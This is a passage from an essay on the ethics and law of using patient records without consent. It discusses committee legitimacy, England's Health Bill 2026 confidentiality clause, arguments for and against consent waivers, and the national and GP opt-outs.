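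Social licence is the account of legitimacy closest to public acceptance. *The social licence for research* (2015), by Pam Carter, Graeme Laurie and Mary Dixon-Woods, uses the idea to explain why care.data failed. Care.data was an NHS England plan to copy family doctors' records into a central database for research, planning and other uses. It had a basis in statute, but the paper argues that it lacked a social licence because it gave people too little reason for trust, disrupted the role they expected their family doctor to play, and left them unsure whether it served the public good. NHS England paused the scheme in 2014 and the government closed it in 2016.

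The idea of social licence explains why a lawful programme can collapse, but it is a poor basis for a committee's right to decide. Nobody issues a social licence, so an organisation may learn that it lacked one only when protests start. A majority can also be relaxed about uses whose risks fall on a few. Most people have nothing in their records that could lose them a job, so their lack of concern is weak evidence of what someone with schizophrenia should have to accept. Public unease is better treated as a warning that something may be wrong with the mandate, the procedure or the use.

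### A checklist

These accounts fail in different places, so a body that draws on all of them has a better claim than one that relies on any single account. Between them they support seven requirements that fit any body deciding on other people's behalf, whether it deals with records or with risks:

1. Public mandate: an elected legislature, or someone answerable to it, gave the body this job in terms that anyone can look up.
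2. Independence from applicants: the people who decide do not gain from approval and do not answer to those who do.
3. Lay membership: some members come from outside the professions that want the approval, and they have a real say in the result.
4. Published reasons: the body publishes what it approved, for whom and why, in enough detail for an outsider to disagree.
5. Limited scope: each approval covers a stated purpose, recipient and period, and a new use needs a new decision.
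6. A way for affected people to challenge a decision: they can find out in time, object, and get an answer from someone able to change the result.
7. Power to stop a use: someone checks what happens after approval and can halt it.

The mandate comes from the delegation account. So does limited scope, because a body that lets permissions expand is no longer doing the job the legislature gave it. Published reasons, a way to challenge decisions and the power to stop a use correspond to the conditions that Daniels and Sabin set. Independence does too, because fair-minded outsiders would not accept a member's personal gain as a reason. Lay members are included because specialists are bad at guessing what patients would find surprising, which matters for both reasonable expectations and social licence. A lay member can report what strikes her as odd, but she is not elected and does not speak for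 40,000 cancer patients.

A body with no mandate cannot give legitimate authorization, because the other six requirements describe how to use a right to decide. A body can meet those six to different degrees, and they depend on one another. Published reasons do little for patients if the minutes appear after the data has been transferred, and a power to stop a use has little effect if nobody checks how the data is being used.

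### Why appeals mostly serve applicants

Most exemption committees have some kind of appeal, but the people who use it are nearly always applicants, so the sixth requirement is harder to meet than it may look. Applicants know that a decision is coming and receive it by letter, while patients have usually never heard of the study. Applicants also have more at stake, since a rejected team may lose three years' work and a grant, while each of the 40,000 patients in its study has little reason to spend a weekend on a complaint.

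The rules are often written as if the applicant were the only party. US federal regulations require a board that disapproves a study to give the investigator its reasons and a chance to respond, but they give no matching right to the people whose consent a board has waived. England lets third parties ask for a review within 14 days. A patient who misses that deadline would have to seek judicial review, promptly and within three months at most, and risk paying the other side's costs.

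Timing makes it worse, because a wrongly rejected study can still start late, but no appeal can undo the disclosure once a team has read Anna's file.

Appeals can skew a committee's record considerably toward approval, even if every appeal gets a fair hearing. Imagine that a committee wrongly rejects ten applications and wrongly approves ten others. Half of the wrongly rejected applicants ask for a review and win, which leaves five bad refusals. Patients find out about one of the bad approvals and get it reversed, which leaves nine. The committee's errors were evenly split before the appeals and now favor approval. Its members will also learn that refusals cause more trouble than approvals.

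A longer deadline would not fix this. A committee could instead publish each approval before any data moves and send it to a paid advocate with the power to demand a second review on patients' behalf. The advocate could act without relying on 40,000 people to notice the minutes.

### A test of delegation: the Health Bill of 2026

If delegation by an elected legislature were enough to make an authorization legitimate, the strongest authorization would be one that ministers and Parliament gave directly, with no committee. A bill now before Parliament comes close to that. The government introduced it on 14 May 2026, according to UK Parliament's *Health Bill* (2026), the official list of the bill's documents. It would allow a single patient record combining everyone's health and social care information in England. Clause 47 would add a section 250E to the National Health Service Act 2006, letting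 the Secretary of State make regulations about who must supply information and who may see it. Under subsection (3), those regulations could provide that processing information in line with them "does not breach any obligation of confidence".

Ministers could not have used section 251 for this, because it does not allow regulations that require the use of confidential information mainly to decide a particular patient's treatment. Parliament left that use to implied consent. Regulations under the new clause could replace implied consent with a general rule, under which no committee would consider particular uses.

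The government's fact sheet, *Health Bill* (2026), bases its case on patient safety. Many patients assume that a hospital can already see their full history, but mostly it cannot. The fact sheet cites a 2025 report on 611 women who died during pregnancy or in the year after, which found that fragmented care and poor communication between providers were a significant factor in nearly half of the deaths. It also reports a public deliberation with 2,000 people in which most respondents favoured the record. Under the plan, patients will see core information on the NHS App from 2028, and staff will see only what their role requires. The stated reason for the clause itself is a worry that organisations will hold back information for fear of breaching confidence.

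The government could add that a committee makes no sense here, because midwives and surgeons would open these records many thousands of times a day, and an elected legislature ought to decide a rule for everybody's care.

The National Data Guardian objected to subsection (3) and told MPs to remove it. Eden Openly, a health-education platform that supports the record, quotes this evidence in its own submission to the Commons committee on the bill. The Guardian warned that lifting the duty "wholesale" "risks eroding the culture of confidentiality within care relationships". The Guardian also answered the worry about nervous organisations by saying that implied consent, an existing statutory duty to share information for a patient's care, and the professional principles on confidentiality already allow this sharing. If ministers still want certainty, they could lift the duty only for supplying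 information to the record, using section 259 of the Health and Social Care Act 2012 as the model.

For example, Anna tells her family doctor about a termination when she is 19, and 30 years later a physiotherapist treating her knee opens her record and reads about it. Under the Guardian's version, the doctor's practice commits no breach by sending the information to the record, but the physiotherapist still owes Anna a duty of confidence and needs a lawful reason to look. Under subsection (3), if the regulations gave physiotherapists access to that part of the record and lifted the duty for them, reading it would breach no duty of confidence, whatever Anna expected. Data protection and human rights law would still apply, but she would have to complain or bring a claim afterwards.

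According to its fact sheet, the bill creates no new legal gateway for planning or research, and Understanding Patient Data agrees in its guide to the bill. A research team that wanted identifiable information from the record without consent would still need something like section 251 support, and so would have to go through the Confidentiality Advisory Group. The bill is therefore more modest on this point than some critics suggest. Pulse, a magazine for family doctors, quoted data experts who called it an "exercise in raw political power" that would let the health secretary share records with companies and researchers.

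That protection depends on the information remaining confidential in law, because section 251 can only lift a duty of confidence that exists. According to the Guardian's evidence, subsection (3) would allow ministers to remove confidentiality from "further processing of data" already in the record. The campaign group medConfidential's *Health Bill* (2026) amendments would remove this doubt by making everything in the record confidential patient information. They would also give the national data opt-out a statutory basis.

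At first sight, the clause does well against the checklist on mandate. Ministers must consult on the regulations and both Houses must approve them, as the law firm Hill Dickinson's *The Single Patient Record* explains. But MPs are voting on the power before they have seen the rules. When one asked in July whether patients could share part of their record and keep the rest private, the minister replied that "all the details will be brought forward in regulations". Parliament will ordinarily have to accept or reject those regulations whole, so an MP who supports the record but thinks physiotherapists should see less of it may never get a vote on that point. Section 251 is also a power to make regulations, but Parliament wrote its main tests into the Act. In clause 47, by Eden Openly's account, the only express safeguard on access is that the Secretary of State must consider the need for adequate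 safeguards.

Independence is weaker still. According to Leiu's *Health Bill*, written for the law firm Burges Salmon, the bill would abolish NHS England and pass most of its functions to the Secretary of State and local health boards. The minister who wrote the access rules would therefore also be responsible for much of the service that relied on them. Ali (2026), a trainee family doctor, makes a related complaint in *Data sovereignty and stewardship* that the bill would move control of each practice's records from its clinicians to politicians.

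As is usual, an organisation facing a fine for failing to supply data would get notice, a chance to make representations and an appeal to a tribunal, while Clause 47 gives patients no comparable procedure. The minister has promised an audit trail, role-based access and a power for clinicians to hide sensitive entries, but none of these was in the bill's text in July.

Delegation supports the Guardian's version of the clause quite well. Parliament can see that it would be permitting notes to be moved into one record for people's care, and it can decide whether that is worth a limited loss of confidence. Delegation gives much less support to lifting the duty for everyone who later opens the record, because Parliament would be handing the minister that choice without knowing what they will decide. Filling this gap does not require a committee, and putting the promised safeguards in the Act,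 with a quick way for patients to restrict access, would do more.

The Commons committee never voted on the Guardian's proposal. An amendment to remove subsection (3) was tabled, but nobody moved it before the committee approved clause 47. On 9 July an MP proposed a health data charter, arguing that everyone agreed on the need for the record but that reasonable privacy concerns could derail it (Beyond the Vote, *Health Bill (Fourteenth sitting)*). The committee finished on 16 July. The Health Foundation's *Briefing* (2026) gave 7 and 8 September as the dates for the final Commons stages. The bill then went to the House of Lords, where Collis expected it to resume on 13 October (*Health Bill threatens to derail Burnham's drive for public control*, 2026). The Health Foundation briefed peers for the Lords committee stage on 26 October. On 1 December the bill was still not law, and PoliticsHome's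 *The single patient record must have trust built into it* (2026) urged Parliament to write patients' rights into it.

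## The argument for authorizing uses without consent, and its objections

Parliament can give a committee the job of deciding which uses of people's records may go ahead without their consent. That doesn't show that any such use is morally acceptable, or that a committee is the best body to choose among them. The case for exemption committees needs a further argument, which has four premises:

1. Some uses of people's information, and some small risks, are permissible without consent.
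2. General rules cannot settle in advance which ones they are.
3. People who want a use should not be the judges of whether it is permissible.
4. A standing committee with a public mandate judges these cases better, or more fairly, than the researcher, a minister, a court, a blanket statute, or a system that asks everyone.

If all four premises are true, a committee can legitimately authorize the uses they cover. Someone who thinks no record may ever be used without consent will reject premise 1. Most critics of ethics boards accept premise 1 and dispute premise 4.

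### Whether any use is permissible without consent

Few people reject premise 1 outright. Doctors in the UK must report certain infectious diseases to the health authorities whether or not the patient agrees, and hardly anyone thinks this wrongs the patient. People disagree about how far the permission extends beyond such cases.

Franklin Miller (2008), in *Research on Medical Records without Informed Consent*, begins with two facts about large studies of existing records: researchers often cannot find the people whose records they need, and those who do consent may not be representative. These facts show that requiring consent can hinder research, but they don't establish that researchers may proceed without it, just as a driver who can't reach a car's owner doesn't thereby get permission to borrow the car. A defender of research without consent also has to show that the patients' claim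 to be asked is weak enough to be overridden.

In *When and Why Is Research without Consent Permissible?* (2016), Luke Gelinas, Alan Wertheimer and Miller argue that research may go ahead without consent when getting consent is impracticable and one of two conditions holds. Either the research infringes no right of the participants, or it infringes a right in a minor way and the expected social value outweighs the infringement. Requiring impracticability is a little surprising where no right is at stake, but asking people can be a mark of respect even when nobody owes them a choice.

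The account leaves open how to tell whether an infringement is minor. Porsdam Mann, Savulescu and Sahakian (2016), in *Facilitating the ethical use of health data for the benefit of society*, answer with a duty of easy rescue. They take it from Peter Singer's example of a man who walks past a shallow pond where a child is drowning. He ought to wade in, since he would only muddy his clothes. More generally, if X can greatly benefit Y with little sacrifice, X ought to do so. Their collective version covers cases where many people each contribute a little. If everyone could post a few millilitres of blood in a vial, and this would end the blood shortage, each person ought to do it. They argue that sharing a health record is similar, because it takes no effort and the only real downside is a slightly higher chance of a leak.

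They estimate that chance by comparing it with driving. In 2009, road accidents killed about 0.01% of Americans and injured about 0.7%. Between the end of 2009 and April 2016, healthcare providers lost or exposed an average of 68,735 records a year, or about 0.02% of the population. Only some of those leaks harmed anyone. They conclude that most research on records carries minimal risk.

The 0.02% leaves out the data-management companies that lost most of the records, on the ground that they do no research. With them included, the average is about 1.07 million records a year, or one person in 300. A single attack can far exceed any average, as in 2024, when one on Change Healthcare, an American payments company, exposed the data of about 190 million people. Both figures measure the danger of storing records, which patients face whether or not anyone uses the records for research. The argument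 depends on how much research adds to that danger, and Porsdam Mann and colleagues accept that nobody knows. The added danger depends heavily on how the study handles the data. A pilot system run for the US Food and Drug Administration left records where they were and sent analysis programs to each data holder, which returned counts and, where possible, only de-identified data. A committee can check for a design like that far more easily than it can estimate the probability of a breach.

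Ploug (2020) argues in *In Defence of informed consent for health record research* that a duty to rescue is a duty to prevent harm, and that Porsdam Mann and colleagues have turned it into a duty to confer benefits whenever doing so is easy. In his example, nobody has a duty to buy an inflatable unicorn for a child who is happily bathing in a pond, even if it is cheap and would delight the child. He adds that a study may only confirm what doctors already know, or produce a treatment that never reaches patients. Someone who wants to prevent as much harm as possible can do so more reliably by giving blood or donating to famine relief.

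Other accounts of rescue fit records even less well. Ploug cites the philosopher Patricia Greenspan, for whom the strict duty arises only when we come across the victim of an accident and nobody else can help. *Is there a civic duty to support medical AI development* sets out similar conditions: the rescuer must be part of an accident-like situation and able to help, nobody else may be better placed, and the rescue must not require sacrificing anything of equal moral importance. Anna has not come across anybody in danger, and the cancer team would get nearly the same answer from the other 39,999 files without hers.

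These objections show that Anna doesn't owe her record to this study in the way the man owes the child a rescue. They weaken the collective version less, because one person's few millilitres of blood make no difference either. Ploug accepts that people have a looser duty to help others, and that the state may coordinate their efforts and tax them to do so. But he thinks a record differs from money because it is personal and because it contributes directly to a particular purpose, which makes the person who supplies it more responsible for the outcome than a taxpayer is. The point about responsibility seems weak for one file in 40,000, but the point about privacy is stronger, since a £10 note reveals nothing about the person who paid it.

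In *Consent and the ethical duty to participate in health data research*, Ballantyne and Schaefer (2018) note that a duty to take part in research might also rest on fairness, since today's patients benefit from what earlier patients contributed, or on a civic duty to support public goods. They do not rely on a duty to rescue. They limit their proposal to data from taxpayer-funded public health systems, and add that patients who receive more care generate more data, so contributions roughly match benefits. They concede, though, that a moral duty to take part does not by itself justify forcing people to do so. For example, Anna may have a duty to visit her lonely aunt, but nobody may drive her there against her will.

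Premise 1 needs only the second ground that Gelinas and his co-authors gave, not a duty of this kind. On that ground, Anna has a real claim to be asked, but the claim can be outweighed when the study is valuable, the added risk is tiny and asking would ruin the result. The same reasoning covers some small physical risks. In the Canadian dialysis trial, patients would have received fluid at one ordinary temperature or another anyway, and nobody usually asks them which they prefer.

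### Wronging people without harming them

The comparison with driving works only if safety is all a patient can lose, but the Havasupai, a small Native American tribe who live in the Grand Canyon, lost something else.

In the early 1990s, members of the Havasupai tribe gave blood to researchers at Arizona State University, hoping to learn why so many of them had diabetes. The consent form described the purpose broadly, as the study of behavioural and medical disorders. Researchers later used the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and the tribe's ancient migration from Asia, which conflicts with the tribe's own account that its people originated in the Grand Canyon. Carletta Tilousi, a member of the tribe, found out in 2003 when she attended a doctoral student's presentation at the university. Members of the tribe sued, and in 2010 the university's governing board agreed to pay 41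 of them $700,000 in total and to return the remaining blood.

The later studies injured nobody. They required no new blood draws, and no one exploited a leak, which is the harm Porsdam Mann and colleagues try to measure. The members still had a serious complaint, because they had given their blood for one purpose and researchers used it for others that many of them would have refused. One of those uses contradicted their account of who they were.

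Philosophers describe this as wronging someone without harming her, meaning that it disregards a claim she has but doesn't make her life go worse. A lodger who reads his landlady's diary has wronged her, even if she never finds out and he never repeats what he read.

In the Havasupai case, the researchers relied on a signed form, not a consent waiver, and the dispute was about how much the form covered. The tribe had also given its samples to particular people for research, whereas hospital records are created to treat patients. But patients also tell their doctors things for a purpose, and a committee that considered only the chance of a leak would have seen nothing wrong with the migration study. A committee also has to ask whether the people concerned would object to the purpose itself.

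Ballantyne and Schaefer argue that losing control of data does not directly affect a person's experiences or the course of her life, so a use without consent is a fairly minor infringement. That is plausible for a study of blood-pressure tablets, but less plausible in the case of the Havasupai, or of a devout Catholic whose fertility records would help a company improve an abortion drug. Even if no one leaks her name and the study does her no harm, it makes her contribute to something she thinks gravely wrong.

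Ploug argues that this is why individuals have to decide. A committee doesn't know Anna's values and cannot weigh risks and benefits as she would. He also describes several harms that would not show up in a count of leaks. Between 12% and 15% of patients in the surveys he cites withhold information from health workers because they worry about privacy, which may make their treatment worse. Research can also add to stigma. One study, based partly on patient records, found that people with a body mass index between 30 and 40 cost society about €1,400 a year more in health care than the average person, and Ploug fears that such figures feed hostility to fat people.

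Individual consent does little about the stigma, however. If 5,000 heavy patients refuse to take part, the researchers can still calculate an average from the rest, and newspapers will apply it to everybody. Ploug replies that potential participants can spot such risks, start a public debate and encourage others to refuse, but a patient who receives a consent form by post is unlikely to organize a campaign. A committee could ask how the team will present the figure, or whether the study is worth doing. It cannot discover which of 40,000 people would feel complicit, but when it can predict that many would, as it often can and could with the abortion drug, it should insist that the researchers ask for consent.

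### Why "they would have agreed" is not consent

Defenders of a waiver often say that the patients would have agreed if asked. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin explained what is wrong with this in *The Original Position* (1973), an essay on John Rawls's theory of justice. Rawls asked what principles people would agree to if they did not know their place in society. Dworkin replied that a hypothetical contract "is no contract at all". If I would have sold you my painting for $100 on Monday, before I learned that it was valuable, you can't make me sell it at that price on Wednesday, because I never actually agreed to the sale.

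The same holds for Anna. Even a correct prediction that she would have released the hospital from its duty does not release it. If it did, a surgeon would not need to ask for consent from any patient whose answer was obvious.

Guessing what someone would want is still appropriate when the person cannot answer. *Surrogate consent to non-beneficial research*, a paper on patients who lack capacity, treats the search for an accurate guess as an implicit acknowledgment of the patient's right to decide. But most patients in a records study can answer, and the researchers have decided not to ask them.

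Predictions about large groups are also unreliable, though Dworkin's argument doesn't depend on this. Largent, Joffe and colleagues (2024), in *The ethical value of consulting community members in non-emergency trials*, describe an American trial that assigned whole clinics to either longer dialysis sessions or usual care. It went ahead under a consent waiver, although patients did get written information. The longer sessions lasted at least four and a quarter hours, against an expected average of about three and a half. Dialysis patients usually attend three times a week, so the plan would have added more than two hours a week. Patients were reluctant to stay longer than others at the same clinic, and the team stopped the trial early because too few followed the plan. Anyone who had assumed that the patients would have agreed was wrong about many of them.

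Evidence about attitudes can still help a committee if it uses the evidence to judge how serious an infringement would be. Most people in the studies that Largent and colleagues review would rather be asked beforehand, but many accept a waiver once they understand that valuable research could not otherwise happen. Older New Zealanders interviewed for *Contribution and legacy* mainly expected not to be identified, and only a few wanted researchers to ask first. In *The acceptability of conducting data linkage research without obtaining consent*, people gave noticeably fewer reasons for requiring consent when the scenario involved patients who had died, although one thought the dead keep some rights over their information.

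Findings like these suggest that most people are less troubled by a linked study of deaths than they would be by a study that names them, but they don't show that the people who object have no claim. Largent and colleagues add that members of minority groups may view waivers less favourably, though the evidence is limited. A national average can hide the views of the group with most reason to object. Who explains the study also matters, because a researcher who hopes people will agree may describe its benefits more vividly than its risks.

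### What a committee can find

A committee's approval is not the consent of the person affected. If Parliament appointed 500 wise people to consider whether Anna's friend may read her diary, their unanimous vote would still not be Anna's permission.

A committee can also find that Anna has no claim against a particular use, for instance because the team will receive only a count of patients by year and nobody will open a file to produce it. Or it can find that she has a claim but that other considerations outweigh it. Most section 251 applications are of the second kind, since researchers who were not going to breach a confidence would not need the committee's support.

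The difference affects what happens afterwards. The philosopher Joel Feinberg imagined a hiker, caught in a blizzard, who breaks into a locked cabin and burns the furniture to stay alive. The hiker acts rightly but still owes the owner for the furniture, because the emergency didn't cancel the owner's right. Similarly, if a committee decides that a cancer study outweighs Anna's claim, the researchers still owe her at least an explanation, as little intrusion as the study allows, and compensation if the data leaks.

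Porsdam Mann and colleagues propose compensation because the benefits of the research are spread across the population while the harm from a leak falls on a few. They would have the state pay anyone who could show that a leak had harmed her, without requiring proof of fault. Existing law in most places makes her go to court. A committee that spoke of having "given consent" for patients would obscure what is owed to those harmed, because someone who truly consents to a risk often has less to complain about if the harm occurs.

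### Whether rules could do the job instead

Premise 2 is partly false. Many applications are so similar that a rule could decide them, and the Confidentiality Advisory Group's list of precedents already works somewhat like a rulebook. Porsdam Mann and colleagues would go further by having ethics committees allow minimal-risk uses of records by default, without consent or lengthy authorization, and leaving harder cases to a national authority.

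Even with a default rule, someone has to decide which cases are harder. For example, a rule that lets researchers use the records of anyone who has died works well for a national study of cancer survival. But it would also let them read the records of suicides in a village of 300, where every neighbour remembers the death and parents might recognize their son in the published paper. The drafters could add exceptions for small places and rare diseases, but they won't foresee every hard case.

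Some of the crucial words are also hard to define. *When is it impractical to ask informed consent?*, a systematic review, found that "impractical" can describe difficulties for the researchers, such as cost or bias, but also for the participant, when the request itself would harm her, invade her privacy or be meaningless. The review also distinguishes a study's plan from its objective, because researchers may be able to ask for consent and still carry out the plan, yet fail to achieve the objective. A rule that uses "impracticable" without defining it leaves somebody to choose between these meanings.

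Another way to avoid case-by-case judgment is to approve organizations instead of individual uses. An American report by the Institute of Medicine proposed letting certified bodies collect and analyse identifiable health information for defined purposes without individual consent. The lawyer Mark Rothstein objected that the proposal was too vague to assess. Certification would suit a cancer registry that does much the same thing every year. But it tests an organization's security and competence, not whether each use is acceptable, so Arizona State University would probably have passed.

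Premise 2 therefore holds for the remaining cases, which are new, sensitive or disputed. These are the cases a committee should decide. Where a committee keeps making the same decision, the legislature or the responsible minister should write it down as a rule, so that people can see it and argue about it.

### Whether the committee is a fair judge

Premise 3 is the old principle that nobody should be a judge in her own cause. It applies even to honest researchers, because someone who has spent six years on a disease will overrate the next study of it and will read a broadly worded consent form as permission for what she wants to do.

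But committee members have interests of their own. A board that approves a study which ends in scandal will be blamed, while one that blocks a study which would have saved lives will probably never hear about it. American university boards also face pressure to approve studies, because the institution that appoints them receives the grants. Premise 3 rules out the researcher as judge, but it doesn't show that the committee is neutral.

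Critics of ethics boards go much further. The law professor Carl Schneider argued in *The Censor's Hand* (2015) that the American boards should be abolished. He told Inside Higher Ed that the system is "virtually a model of how to regulate badly". In a passage quoted by the economist Chris Blattman, he calls it "lawless and unaccountable" and says that boards regulate more research, in more detail, than they can responsibly review. Schrag (2011), in *The case against ethics review in the social sciences*, complains that committees impose silly restrictions, lack expertise, apply the wrong principles and are a solution in search of a problem. Hammersley (2023), in *Social research is being stymied by excessive ethical oversight*, argues that rules designed for medical interventions now distort or prevent harmless projects at British universities.

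Some of this has persuaded people who want to keep the boards. In *Research Censorship on Campus*, Annas calls Schneider's case "simultaneously over-the-top and compelling". *Social science and ethics review* (2012), a reply to Schrag, agrees with him that there is little empirical evidence that review is beneficial. Blattman thinks Schneider goes much too far in denying that boards protect anyone, but admits that he thought twice before posting the criticism in case it offended the boards.

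These objections apply differently to exemption committees, because the duty of confidence would remain if the committee were abolished. If a university abolished review for interviews, a historian could approach retired miners, who could agree to talk or refuse, because the board had restricted something people were otherwise free to do. If England abolished the Confidentiality Advisory Group and put nothing in its place, the hospital would still owe Anna a duty of confidence, and the cancer team would ordinarily have no way to set it aside. An exemption committee removes a protection, so Schneider's worry about censorship has little force against it.

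His charge of lawlessness is stronger. A board that wrongly requires consent wastes a researcher's time, but one that wrongly waives it takes a choice away from people who aren't present. Largent and colleagues note that boards reach different conclusions about waivers even when they review the same study, so whether a patient gets a choice can depend on which board reviews it.

### Being subject to someone else's discretion

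Republican political philosophers would object even to a committee that always judged well. In this tradition (unrelated to the American party), freedom means not living at another's mercy. Philip Pettit's *Republicanism* (1997) argues that a slave with a kind master is unfree even if the master never interferes, because he could interfere whenever he liked. A patient whose privacy depends on a committee's good sense might seem to be in a similar position, on a much smaller scale, because she has to hope that the committee won't expose her secrets.

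Pettit accepts that some people may hold power over others. On his view, power dominates people when it is arbitrary, meaning that its holder need not track their interests and they cannot effectively contest its use. A judge can send a defendant to prison without dominating him, because the judge must apply public law, give reasons and face an appeal. So the republican objection supports strong checks on the committee, and it shows why good decisions cannot make up for a lack of checks. A committee whose appeals process mostly serves applicants does badly by this standard.

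The alternatives to a committee also leave patients exposed. A minister answers to voters, but has little time for individual studies and may be responsible for the service that wants the data. A court is independent and hears both sides, but only once somebody brings a case, which few patients will do over one study. Before section 251 existed, doctors in England who disclosed records in the public interest had to guess how a judge might later rule. A blanket statute treats everyone alike and gives nobody discretion. Denmark comes close to this, as researchers there can carry out most studies that use only national registers without consent or ethics committee approval. Under such a system, nobody outside the project has to ask whether patients would find a particular study's purpose repugnant.

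Asking everyone for consent is the most respectful option, and a committee should have to explain why it is not available. Ploug supports a tiered system in which people could agree in advance to broad categories of research and ask to be consulted individually about others. This would make many waivers unnecessary, but it would still leave gaps in the data. Porsdam Mann and colleagues report that when Hamburg's cancer registry began to require consent, registrations fell by 70% and research on the registry stopped.

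Premise 4 is therefore true only of some committees. A committee that is independent, publishes its reasons in time and answers to people other than applicants does better than the alternatives on new and disputed cases. One without those features may be no fairer than a minister, and is harder for voters to remove.

### Which uses the argument covers

The argument works best for research on existing records when asking for consent would defeat the purpose or reach too few of the people concerned, the study keeps the data secure, and patients have reason to accept its purpose. Anna's cancer study meets these conditions if the team can show that a letter to the surviving patients would not have been enough. The argument also covers a few trials that compare ordinary treatments whose differences patients would hardly notice. It would not cover the longer dialysis sessions, because two hours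 a week matters to patients.

The argument does not cover studies for which consent is practicable. Ballantyne and Schaefer disagree. For public-sector data, they would replace the impracticability test with a stricter test of public good, backed by legislation, secure data and published minutes of both approvals and refusals. Their proposal depends on an enforceable duty to share records, which the arguments from rescue and fairness do not establish. Without that duty, if researchers could get a sound answer with a £1,000 mailing, nothing outweighs the patients' claim to be asked.

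Their test of public good is still worth borrowing. It bars sponsors from suppressing results and gives weight to research on groups that trials usually leave out, such as pregnant women and patients with several illnesses. It also forbids patenting or commercializing the results, which seems too strict. A company might never develop a blood test for bowel cancer if it could not sell it, and then the patients who gave up their privacy would not benefit.

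The argument doesn't justify letting a committee approve bodily interventions that go beyond trivial variations in ordinary care. Nor does it justify letting researchers break a promise about how they would use someone's samples, which was the main complaint in the Havasupai case. Porsdam Mann and colleagues would forbid records research that carries a significant possibility of grievous harm, except in an overwhelming emergency. Their example is a study of people who have suffered extreme harassment, where a leak could tell a violent man his victim's new address. If a committee can put a limit on the harm to each person in a study, it can weigh that harm against what the study might find. But when a mistake could injure large numbers of people outside the study, there may be no such limit, and a finding of minimal risk to participants would be little reason to approve the study.

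## Opt-outs, notice and consultation as partial substitutes for consent

A person who consents to a study has learned about it, had the chance to refuse, and given permission. A committee that waives consent can still require parts of this. Notice lets people know about the use, and an opt-out lets them refuse it. In community consultation, a few people who resemble the participants question the plan before the study starts. None of these is permission, so a hospital that puts up a poster and then sends Anna's file to the cancer team has not been released from its duty to her. But these measures can make the infringement smaller, and committees often rely on them in judging a waiver acceptable.

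### Notice

O'Rourke and colleagues argue that researchers with a waiver of consent should tell participants about the study by default, and should need a specific justification for not doing so. Researchers often assume that a waiver frees them from telling participants anything, but many people want to know whether they are in a study even when nobody needs their agreement. O'Rourke and colleagues draw on Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give a person the convincing illusion of a good life. Nozick thought we should not want this, because it matters to us what we are really doing and with whom. In a much smaller way, a patient is mistaken about her relationship with her doctor if she thinks he is only treating her when he is also collecting data for a trial.

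Notices vary a good deal in how much information they contain. In an American trial of ways to help older people plan their future care, clinics put up posters saying that they used anonymous data from health records for research. The posters gave a phone number for questions and opting out but did not describe the study. Researchers in another trial, which sent text messages encouraging people to take their heart medicines, wrote to every participant with the study's sponsor, purpose and details. Posters are cheap, but O'Rourke and colleagues ask how many people read them.

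Sometimes researchers can offer only notice. Largent and colleagues describe a trial that compared two ways of staffing an intensive care unit at night, one of which added a senior specialist to the trainees. Staffing was assigned in blocks of seven nights, and everyone on the unit had the same doctors, so no patient could opt out. The researchers could still tell patients about the trial. With notice, a patient who disliked the plan could have done little except complain, but she would have known that the rota was part of an experiment.

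Advance notice can also spoil a study, as it would have in the trial of bowel cancer reminders. Researchers can usually tell people afterwards instead, which is too late for them to avoid taking part but still allows them to complain.

### England's two opt-outs

Patients in England can opt out of data sharing in two ways. The GP opt-out, officially a "type 1" opt-out, is recorded at the patient's GP practice. According to NHS Digital's *Care Information Choices*, it stops information from leaving the practice for any purpose except the patient's own care. The National Data Opt-out, which began in May 2018, is linked to the patient's NHS number and applies at hospitals and other organisations. It covers research and planning and remains in force after the patient dies.

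In November 2024 there were 3,619,104 national opt-outs, and 5.40% of people registered with a family doctor had one, according to NHS England Digital's *National Data Opt-Out*. The figure for the GP opt-out is less certain because nobody records those opt-outs centrally, according to a government answer in Parallel Parliament's *Medical Records*. In *Opt out rates over time* (2026), the campaign group medConfidential used NHS contract-monitoring data to estimate that about 2.0 million people, or 3.3%, had a GP opt-out in March 2025.

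Where the national opt-out applies, an organisation must remove the person's whole record from the dataset. It may not strip out the identifiers and keep the rest unless what remains counts as anonymous (NHS England Digital, *Applying the national data opt-out*).

But the opt-out applies to fewer uses than most people would guess. According to the Health Research Authority's *National Data Opt Out*, the only research studies that need to apply it are those the Confidentiality Advisory Group has reviewed. NHS England Digital's *Operational policy guidance document* explains that this is because the policy follows the common-law duty of confidentiality. If a patient has agreed to a particular study, that agreement overrides her general opt-out. If the law requires a hospital to disclose data, it must do so even if the patient has opted out. Using anonymous data breaches nobody's confidence,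 so the opt-out does not apply to it. According to NHS England Digital's *Background to the national data opt-out*, the government based the policy on the National Data Guardian's review, which included the exclusion of anonymised data among its eight principles.

This is reasonable if the patient's worry is that somebody will read her file. It does not help a patient who objects to the purpose, such as the Catholic woman whose fertility records would help improve an abortion drug, because her record can still enter the study without her name. Whether her refusal applies also depends on a technical judgment about when data are anonymous. medConfidential reads the government-commissioned Goldacre Review of 2022 as concluding that data about individual patients remain identifiable. The GP opt-out protects her better here because it keeps her record inside the practice before anybody decides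 whether a version of it is anonymous.

The national opt-out does not apply to the Federated Data Platform, which the American company Palantir supplies to the NHS under a £330 million contract. The government's reply to a petition, copied on repetition.me, gave the reason that no product on the national part of the platform processes confidential patient information that the opt-out would cover. Some patients have objected under data protection law instead, and 44,000 people had done so by the end of September 2026, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Palantir NHS data platform*. Others registered the national opt-out anyway. A minister told MPs that opt-outs had risen by about 60,000 in four months and that he was worried about mistrust of Palantir, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Health minister says mistrust of Palantir is pushing NHS patients to opt*, but by the government's account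 those registrations do not take anyone's data off the national platform.

The number of opt-outs is a poor measure of how many people object. The opt-out rate more than doubled in 2021, from about 2.2% to 5.4% by medConfidential's figures, when the NHS tried to collect family doctors' records for planning and research. (The minister's letter puts the earlier rate below 1%, which cannot be right because official statistics counted 1.6 million opt-outs in July 2018.) A million or more people are more likely to have heard about the opt-out that year than to have suddenly begun to care about privacy. Registering also takes effort. A family that could once use a single form now needs a paper form for the GP opt-out, an online process for each person over 13, and a different paper form for younger children.

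medConfidential reports that about 20% of people in polls believe they have opted out, and that close to half say they would do so once somebody describes the current rules to them neutrally. It is a campaign group, and people often tell pollsters they will do things that they never get round to. Even so, a large share of the people whose silence lets their records into a study either think they have already refused or might refuse if they knew more.

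Opting out does not always mean opposing research. In Understanding Patient Data's *About the UK Patient Data Sentiment Tracker*, 42% of people who had opted out supported using patient data to develop digital tools, compared with an average of 35%. The survey presumably relies on self-reports, so some of these people may wrongly believe they have registered an opt-out. Still, the result suggests that many people who opt out want some control over their records and would agree to particular uses if asked.

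### When a committee overrides a registered refusal

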